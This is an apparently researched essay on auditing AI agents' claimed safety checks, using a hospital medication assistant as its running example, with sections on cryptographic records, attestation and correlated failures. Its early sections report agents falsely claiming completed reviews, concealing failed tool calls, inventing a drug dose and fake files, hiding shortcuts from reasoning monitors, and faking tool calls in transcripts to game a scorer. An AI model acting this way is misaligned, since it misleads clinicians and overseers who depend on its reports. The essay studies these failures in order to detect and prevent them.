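Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that opened every file. Most of the defects they missed were in material they hadn't read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received every line needed to identify them, and hardly any otherwise. But the ratio of 1.8 also reflects differences between the tasks. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, probably because many of them were reviewing proofs, where defects were hardest to spot.

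Even the agents that opened every file missed almost a third of the defects. In 17.8% of those runs, they had read less than half of the lines. Reading every line wouldn't guarantee a proper check either. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. They suggest that the model may recognise a familiar argument and reconstruct it instead of checking the one on the page. Similarly, an AI assistant on a hospital ward might open the record of a patient with failing kidneys and then calculate the dose for someone with healthy kidneys.

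In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to use subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 out of 600 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but because there were fewer incomplete reviews, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. A hospital that made this change to its assistant would see fewer skipped checks, but it would have even less reason to expect the assistant to disclose the remaining ones.

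None of the five tasks is a safety-critical operation. The designers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates apply to demanding reviews. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Anthropic has since released newer models, including those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and these may behave differently.

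The AI judge is a smaller concern. Fixed rules applied to the transcripts determined which files an agent had opened, and the judge assessed only the wording of the reports. It classified every incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer each time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely omitted something, and both count as misleading. But consistency doesn't show that people would have classified the reports the same way.

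### Answers after a tool has failed

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Agents could have finished the work in OverclaimBench, but each of these tasks had an obstacle that kept them from doing it as asked. An honest agent would report the obstacle or disclose where its answer came from.

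| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | That it never read the file | 63% |
| The file lacks the needed information | That the answer isn't in the file | 76% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | That it used the other file | 54% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | That the download failed | 72% |
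| The file doesn't exist | That it found no such file | 61% |

In one case an agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, so it picked a number and gave a plausible explanation. When the requested file didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45% of tasks. A fake file is worse for a physician than a skipped look-up because it looks like evidence.

These rates apply only after something has gone wrong, and they don't show how often tools fail in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-5 as the judge, although it was one of the models they tested. GPT-5 never concealed that a file didn't exist, but it concealed a failed download in 72.5% of tasks and a broken file reader in 62.5%, so a certifier who tested only the missing file would have passed it.

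The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the models concealed failures. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of failures concealed fell from 88% to 48%, from 88% to 53% and from 95% to 73%. Telling the models not to guess and to report any anomaly also helped, but they still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures. Hospitals like fixed formats because other software can read them. If the form offers only "found" and "none found", the assistant cannot truthfully record a failed look-up, so the form needs a "cannot tell" option.

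### Ten announcements of a fix

A much smaller study concerns AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents work on problems together. One account on it announces repairs to the platform's code and marks them "PASS". Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, searched 179 announcements and found ten that claimed a specific change to a specific file. They then looked in each file for the protective code the announcement described, and it was missing in four of the ten cases.

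Code existed for all four of the ten announced fixes that the search had failed to confirm. For two, it was in a different file from the one named, and for a third it was in a file with the right name but in a folder that wasn't searched. For the fourth, the code was among the files searched, and Lei and Lei could no longer reproduce the reason for their original verdict. They run the platform, and a human author operates the account that announced the fixes, so the errors may not be an AI's.

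The study also included a weaker test, which required the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement. Three of the ten claims failed it. But people normally announce a repair after making it, so a truthful announcement could easily fail. The study is more useful as a lesson in checking reports than as an estimate of how often they are false. If a report names the wrong file, the checker will look in the wrong place, and a checker who doesn't record exactly what she searched for can't defend her verdict later.

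### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the medication assistant's reasoning includes "I looked up the antibiotic against warfarin and found no interaction." This is no better evidence of a look-up than the same sentence in the final report. The evidence is the query and the database's reply, which the transcript also contains if the look-up happened.

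Written reasoning is more useful when the check is a calculation. The assistant might write that the limit is 5 milligrams per kilogram, that the patient weighs 60 kilograms, and that the proposed 280 milligrams is therefore below the patient's limit of 300 milligrams. A pharmacist can compare the weight with the chart and the limit with a reference book, then redo the multiplication. If all three are right, the dose is below the limit, even if the assistant chose the dose before writing any reasoning.

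The reasoning can also reveal a skipped check. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using one language model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, during coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one. If the reasoning contains "the database is slow, so I'll assume there is no interaction", a certifier has strong evidence that the check didn't run.

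Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. Training can also make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

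A reader who noticed every mention of a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), but mentions fell, so someone who only counted them would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. These figures come from a small run that contributed to no released model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

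To rely on written reasoning, a certifier would need to know whether the developer had trained on it and how well the model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

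### What developers report

Developers describe their own tests of a new model in a system card. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. So both companies treat false reports of finished work as a known problem.

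A developer's score is hard to compare with the OverclaimBench rates, because the result depends on task length and on whether silence counts. The denominator also matters. In an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, which Smyth and colleagues also cite, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found. The share of all sessions with a false report could be much lower. A hospital would need to know what share of the assistant's claimed checks never took place, measured on prescriptions like its own.

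### Finding a skipped check in a transcript

A hospital with the assistant's transcripts wouldn't have to rely on the assistant's reports, but somebody would have to examine thousands of transcripts. AI auditors are only moderately good at this. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested them on 596 transcripts, most of them synthetic, averaging 24 steps. In one, the agent fails to look up a hotel's address, says it has retrieved all the addresses, and makes one up.

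Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe transcripts from safe ones. It scored 36 when it had to locate the faulty steps and identify the exact type of failure, even though a location within three steps of the right one counted as correct. These F1 scores combine the share of real faults that the auditor finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. An auditor like this could help a hospital decide which transcripts to examine first, but it would often be wrong about what had failed.

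Simple searches work better on narrow questions. Smyth and colleagues found out which files an agent had opened without using AI, by having a program search the transcript for lines from each file. A hospital could likewise run a program on every prescription to look for five queries that name the patient's medicines and five replies without an error message.

### Lost track, trained habit or deception

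Agents in OverclaimBench do not seem to have reported work they hadn't done mainly because they lost track of it. The files for each task fitted within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the largest set took up 76% of the smallest window. An agent can still lose count when the files fit, but if that were the main cause, most false claims should come from runs that had missed only a few files. Instead, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

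Training may reward the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, "I read all 240 proofs" may score higher than an admission that 113 are unread. Or the training tasks may have been so short that the agent always finished them, so training never separated doing the work from reporting it. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this work, yet in OverclaimBench they misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Either this training doesn't carry over to long tasks that can be completed, or something else also causes the false claims.

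Guo and colleagues suggest a related cause. An agent often receives "file not found" as one line of text among many, with no strong penalty for carrying on, so it treats the failure as minor and fills the gap from what it already knows. The effect of the fixed answer formats fits this explanation, but it would also fit an agent that wants to look competent, so the effect can't show whether the agent means to deceive.

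Deliberate deception would require the agent to have some internal record that the work is unfinished and to write the report in order to hide it. The transcripts show that the information was available, but not that the agent used it when it wrote the answer. In the Xarelto case, the log contained the line "Dose found: None" before the agent gave its number. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report looks like a success when the run failed.

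None of these studies can separate the three explanations. An experimenter could test whether the agent lost track of which files it had opened by showing it a list of the unopened ones just before it writes the report. If the false claims then disappeared, forgetting would be the likely cause. To test the effect of training, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with graders who see only the report and one with graders who also check the transcript.

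A model's internal activity might provide evidence of intent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes tools that Anthropic uses to read this activity and judge whether awareness of being tested shaped what a model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits. Similar readouts might show whether a model registers that a check is missing while it reports the check as done. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model could report more or less honestly in tests than on the ward.

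A false "checked" is useless to the physician whatever caused it, but the cause matters to a certifier because it affects whether she can trust the transcript. If an agent loses track, its transcript remains accurate, and a simple search will show that a query is missing. A deceptive agent might alter the transcript too. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Searching a transcript for five database queries wouldn't protect the hospital if the agent could write them in, so the hospital would need signed records from a system that the agent can't alter.

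## Records that prove a check ran

A digital signature shows who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. If the hospital's database server signs a statement that it answered five queries at 14:05, and the medication assistant has no access to the signing key, the assistant can't fake that statement. But a count and a time don't show that the check ran on the dose the patient received, because the queries may have concerned another dose or another patient.

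### What the record has to tie together

A complete record identifies the checker's exact version, the action it examined, the data it used, the result, the time, and the action that somebody finally carried out. Each omission leaves room for a different mistake or fraud:

| Missing from the record | What could happen on the ward |
|---|---|
| Checker's version | The vendor replaced the interaction list overnight, and nobody can tell which list the program used |
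| Action examined | The program checked 250 milligrams, and its result appears beside a proposal for 500 |
| Data used | The look-up ran on yesterday's medicine list, without the warfarin that a doctor added this morning |
| Result | The database returned an error, and the assistant wrote "none found" |
| Time | The assistant reuses last week's result, or runs the check after the nurse has given the dose |
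| Action carried out | The physician signs for the dose that passed, and the pump delivers another |

Engineers usually link such items with hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from files or messages. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find a different file with the same fingerprint. A record can therefore identify a long patient chart or a whole program in one line, without disclosing its contents. If the server signs the hashes as a single message, nobody can later attach the clean result to a different dose.

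In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs such a record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The record includes hashes of both the file the applicant submitted and the cleaned-up text the model read, so an auditor can check whether anyone altered the proposal in between. It also covers the model, the scoring rubric, the scores and a timestamp from an outside authority. The rubric's hash is useful only if outsiders know which rubric the agency had approved, so the agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes in advance. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep that list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. A vendor has the same conflict if it alone decides which version of the medication check counts as approved.

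The action carried out is harder to include, since it happens after the check and often on another machine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash in advance, through a server that the agent doesn't control. For one email, the server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and a matching hash that the gateway had computed itself. For another, the agent's log contained a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server had no approval. Assuming the server's log was complete, the second email refutes the firm's claim, even though somebody may have clicked "yes" in the chat window.

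### Logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary log is a file to which software adds a line for each event. An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace, and so can an agent that has obtained an administrator's access. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, exposes such edits with a hash chain. Each row stores a hash that depends on the row before it:

hash of row n = H(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

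If someone changes row 40, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash breaks the link to row 41, and so on to the end of the log. An administrator could still quickly recompute every later row. To make such a rewrite detectable, the operator regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator or a public log. A rewritten chain would not match the deposited hash, although rows added since the last deposit could still be rewritten undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such deposits, anyone who relies on the log has to trust its operator.

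An outsider may need to confirm one entry without seeing the others, perhaps because they concern other patients. To allow this, engineers arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. Confirming an entry takes about one hash per level, so doubling the log adds only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The public logs of website certificates already use such trees.

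None of this shows that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all. If the assistant proposes a dose without a look-up and nothing reports the omission, the hash chain stays intact.

To find the gap, a hospital needs a second record that the assistant doesn't write. It could compare the look-up log with the pharmacy's dispensing record. If a dose was dispensed without a look-up, it wasn't checked. A look-up with no dispensed dose may mean that the physician rejected the proposal or that the pharmacy's record has gaps. If the hospital has lost an hour of the look-up log, it can't tell whether the doses from that hour were checked, and Zhao would call a claim about them "undecidable". From December 2027, the EU's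 AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao notes that the rule doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Attestation step by step

A log entry also doesn't show which program produced it. Hardware can provide that evidence through attestation, a signed statement of which program ran, on which input and with what output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a common problem. A developer offers an AI agent online and claims that a safety filter examines its answers, but wants to keep the agent's design private, so users can't check whether the filter is there.

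The filter runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The process has five steps:

1. The developer loads a public program that contains the filter and controls everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. The hardware computes the program's hash, known as its measurement.
2. The developer loads the private agent into this program. The measurement doesn't cover the agent.
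3. A user sends an input, x. The program runs the agent, applies the filter, produces a response, r, and computes Hash(x, r).
4. The hardware platform signs a document containing the measurement and Hash(x, r). The developer has no access to the signing key.
5. The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificate. She also computes the measurement from the public source code, hashes her input and the response, and compares both results with the document.

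If the developer had changed or removed the filter, the measurement would be different. Verification detected every change when Jin and colleagues altered a line of the filter's code ten times, and a byte of the signed document and the response a hundred times each.

The protection slowed the filter and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%. Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The protected server cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the small ordinary server that would have been enough without the protection. The delay would hardly matter to a physician who waits a few seconds for a proposed dose.

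The filter itself caught only 54% of the unsafe items in a set of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe items would pass, each with a valid proof that the filter had examined it. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

A pass from this filter is weak evidence that an item is safe. The filter passed 46% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, so by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 0.46/0.89, or about a half. If 2% of items were unsafe beforehand, about 1% of those that pass still are. Attestation would help more with the medication check, which runs on only 70% of doses, because it could supply the evidence that lowers the physician's risk from 0.78% to 0.21%.

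Because the filter is public, a developer could also test answers against it until harmful ones pass. If the public program has a flaw, the private agent might use it to bypass the filter. In the experiments, the filter was a language model on another company's servers, which the measured program called over the internet. The attestation could show which service the program was written to call, but users had to trust that service to run the right model.

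### Attesting every step of an agent's run

The medication assistant takes several steps before it proposes a dose, and a proof about only the last step wouldn't show whether the assistant had skipped a look-up. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that attests the whole run. The system is designed for regulators who want to test an AI agent before its release without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

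KNOX separates planning from acting. One model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order, before any outside text can influence it. For the assistant, the list might be five look-ups and then one proposal. A second model carries out the task, and a monitor compares the hash of each action with the hash of the next expected one. If the second model tried to propose a dose after only four look-ups, the monitor would block the action and record the attempt.

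The run leaves a chain of signed statements covering these points:

- the plan, and the request from which the planner produced it;
- the weights, input and output of each model call;
- each action, the rules that applied to it, and whether the monitor allowed it;
- any interruption, and the point at which the run stopped;
- any helpers that the agent started, and the tasks they received.

A hash chain links the steps, and the hardware signs the final hash together with the layout of the run. This single signature takes about 4 milliseconds and covers every step. It also covers the weights, so a hospital could detect if a vendor had changed the model without telling it. The monitor writes the record, and every tool call has to go through it, which helps keep the record complete.

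Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with 40 simulated applications. The exact comparisons blocked every tool call outside the plan and allowed every one within it. However, KNOX relies on another language model to judge whether a disclosure of personal data breaks a privacy law, because that depends on meaning. This model blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the tested agents, but only 81.8% of those by a third. An attestation can prove what the model output, but not that the output was correct.

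The added work took less than 1% of the running time. That excludes the overhead of using protected hardware, which was below 7% in other benchmarks.

The monitor can still miss requests that a tool makes to the operating system. With the monitor alone, KNOX stopped 74% of unauthorised requests in one test, and it needed an operating-system filter to stop the rest. The hardware signature doesn't directly confirm that this filter was installed, and Duddu and colleagues leave the fix to future work. The plan may also be wrong. If the planner omits one of the patient's medicines, the monitor will enforce four look-ups instead of five.

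The most serious weakness is that Duddu and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the machine. They cite recent attacks that extracted secrets from protected environments through the memory hardware. A vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers has such physical access. A certifier who distrusts the vendor would do better to have a third party run the hardware, though she would then have to trust that party.

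### Proving the computation

Cryptographic proofs can be checked without trusting a chip. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a model's exact weights, then proves that this model turned a given prompt into a given answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else, so the weights stay secret.

Many of these systems turn the computation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier tests an equation at one point, chosen at random from about 2^124 possibilities, a false equation will almost certainly fail. The verifier can run a few such tests instead of repeating billions of multiplications.

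Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of a 32-billion-parameter model's work in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (*Sable*, 2026). That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents. The chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 2^103.

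Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and publishing about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit auditors of models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens a second on one processor, although by default each proof confirms only one token of the answer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to cover commercial services without changing how they run their models, but has not yet established that the version with the main results is zero-knowledge.

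Because these proofs are exact, Sable avoids rounding differences between machines by proving the work of a whole-number version of the model. This version's first choice of next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. If a hospital measured the check's detection probability on the original model and then used the provable version, the measured probability might not apply.

Other methods take less computation. The same paper that timed zkLLM proposes revealing only the values along a path through the network. A client can check these in 12 milliseconds, but the rest of the computation goes unchecked. An auditor with the weights can also run the model again and compare the results. Cankaya (2026) showed that software can predict a model's exact output across several generations of NVIDIA processors, so the auditor may not need the same hardware.

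| Method | What it shows | Whom one must trust | Cost with a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | What the operator's software recorded | Everyone who can edit the log | Almost nothing |
| Hash-chained log with outside deposits | That nobody changed the entries after the deposit | Whoever wrote the entries, and the outsider | *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for under a millisecond per event |
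| Attestation | Which program ran, on which input, with what output | The hardware platform, and whoever can physically reach the machine | 25–38% more time, plus 0.1 seconds per attestation, for Jin and colleagues |
| Cryptographic proof | That a given model computed a given output | The proof's mathematics and the software that checks it | 41–50 times the running time for Solberg, without zero knowledge |

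Cryptographic proof is the strongest method in the table, but a weaker one is sometimes more useful. Suppose the assistant's model writes "Checked for harmful interactions, none found" without querying the database. A cryptographic proof could show, beyond reasonable doubt, that this model produced the sentence, even though the sentence is false. The look-up happens in the database, outside the model, so a signed reply from the database server is better evidence of it and takes far less computation to produce. Proofs of a model's computation matter most when the model itself does the checking, as with the content filter.

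### How the word "unverified" gets lost

Even a good record doesn't help a decision-maker who reads only a summary of it. In many AI systems, one model proposes an action, another summarises the proposal, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a monitor bases its decision on the shortened version. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens to the label "unverified" through these steps.

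Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, that would be legitimate only with authorisation. Each came with a note containing another agent's claim, labelled as unverified, that the action was authorised. When Hu removed only the label, the average probability that a monitor approved the action rose from 5% to 60% with one model and from 9% to 98% with another. Some models ignored the label. One approved 4% of the actions when the note contained no claim of authorisation, and 99% when it contained a claim labelled "unverified".

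Nobody has to remove the label on purpose. Summaries lost its meaning in 10% to 13% of cases, and the models that shortened notes for storage lost it in 36% to 90%. Hu then ran the full sequence with three monitors:

| Monitor | Risky actions approved: label intact | Risky actions approved: after the full sequence | Safe actions refused: label intact | Safe actions refused: after the full sequence |
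|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The two right-hand columns show that, with the label intact, the monitors also refused many of Hu's 16 safe actions, and one refused all of them. The label seems to have made them more likely to refuse any action, safe or risky. Without it, they approved nearly all the safe actions but also most of the risky ones, so a hospital wouldn't want the monitors to behave as they did in either case.

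Better summaries helped only a little. When Hu used a summariser that kept the warning 98% of the time, two of the monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. These summaries often stated first that the action was authorised and put the warning at the end. Instructing monitors to accept only verified authorisation worked for two models, but it made a third more sensitive to the missing label and led a fourth to reject many legitimate requests.

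These were mostly small models, well behind the best available in late 2026, and the notes concerned permission, not harm. But an asserted check could easily be reported as a verified one in the same way. For example, a summariser might shorten "The assistant reports that it found no interaction; no database record attached" to "no interactions".

Hu proposes storing the verification status as structured data in a separate field attached to the claim, and having the monitor read that field directly before it approves anything. On the ward, the field could hold the hash of the dose and a link to the database server's signed reply. Ordinary software would compare the two and show the physician "no record of a look-up" if they didn't match, whatever the summary contained.

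Hu didn't build or test such a system. A smaller experiment suggests that the status field has to bypass the language models entirely. When Hu put the status in a structured field but still sent it through a summariser, the status survived about 85% of the time with one model and 10% with another. The second model had preserved the same warning every time when it was written in plain prose. It is also untested whether monitors that receive the correct status would use it well. One monitor refused every safe action when the label was in plain view.

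## Checks that share the system's errors

A hospital that doubts the medication assistant's check can add a second one. Suppose each check misses 1% of harmful doses. If their misses are independent, the second check will miss 1% of the harmful doses that get past the first, so 0.01% of all harmful doses will get past both.

The misses often aren't independent. If both checks use the same medicine list, and a doctor forgot to add warfarin to it, neither can find an interaction with warfarin. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why safety standards require safeguards to be independent. Suppose common causes account for a tenth of each check's misses, or 1,000 of every million harmful doses. Both checks miss those 1,000 and about 81 more by coincidence, roughly eleven times as many as independent checks would both miss.

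| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two checks, per million harmful doses | Missed by all of three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The table assumes that a common cause defeats every check at once, so a third check removes only the coincidences.

Two checks can miss the same harms even if they share no faulty input, because some harms are harder to find than others. Suppose both checks catch every well-known harmful interaction, and each misses half of the obscure ones, which make up 2% of the total. Each check then misses 1% of all harmful interactions. Even if each check misses obscure interactions at random, both will miss a quarter of them. That is 0.5% of all harmful interactions, 50 times the 0.01% expected if the checks were fully independent.

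Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much can depend on the assumption that programs fail independently. In their example, three separately written programs control an aircraft by majority vote, once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong in an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. For very reliable systems, testing can't establish how often programs fail together. The chance that two do so has to be below the target for the whole system, so measuring it is as impractical as testing the whole system against that target.

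### Programs written apart that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

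Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The students' shared classrooms don't explain the difference, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some faults were misconceptions. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

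Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent this method of writing several versions, and some of his former students disputed the result. They attributed it to a casual programming process, too little testing and the small size of the programming problem. They said that in their own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and that programs with different faults can do so too. The UCLA researchers had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs did test independence and also rejected it, using a method close to UCLA's and with one of the critics on the team. This result seems to be the strongest reply because it doesn't depend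 on who is right about the students. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence may overstate reliability, not that using several versions is useless.

One objection, from the critic Mark Joseph, matters more for a harm check than for an aircraft. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make *similar* errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson counted any failure by a majority, since a system that gives no answer has also failed. But some systems can safely stop. Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the results differed, so only a shared wrong answer was dangerous.

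### One AI model checking another

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests were written in three programming languages by agents built on different companies' models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs contained the same geometry error. They calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

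Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on each one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12 models and 224 programming problems, also reports a limited gain. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. On ordinary inputs, 65.9%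 of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and this rose to 71.8% on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. That is discouraging for safety, where a second check is often needed for unusual cases.

Models that judge text also tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

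effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while Kohli's model of independent judges predicted fewer than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, a physician who sees that nine models approved a dose should not multiply their error rates together to estimate the chance that all nine are wrong. Using another type of AI judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that "decision models" and language models tend to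 err in the same places.

A different model can still catch errors that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, from another company, raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

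What the check looks for also matters. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill. It confirms the total and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. In their method, the model that proposes an action also checks it, by listing specific ways the action could be wrong and then looking for evidence of each without changing anything. An agent using this method completed 84.7% of the harder tasks in a set of simulated apps, compared with 63.5% for one that looked for evidence in favour of its actions. The medication assistant could apply the method by searching the notes for a recent change of medicine instead of confirming that the chart contains a list.

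### Falsified readings on a power grid

A check for harm doesn't help if the data that would reveal the harm are false. Xia (2026) studied this problem in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, using a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations. Too much solar output can push the local voltage above its limit, so the grid's operator holds some of the output back. An AI agent asks to release more, and a program called a gate calculates the effect on voltages and approves or rejects the request.

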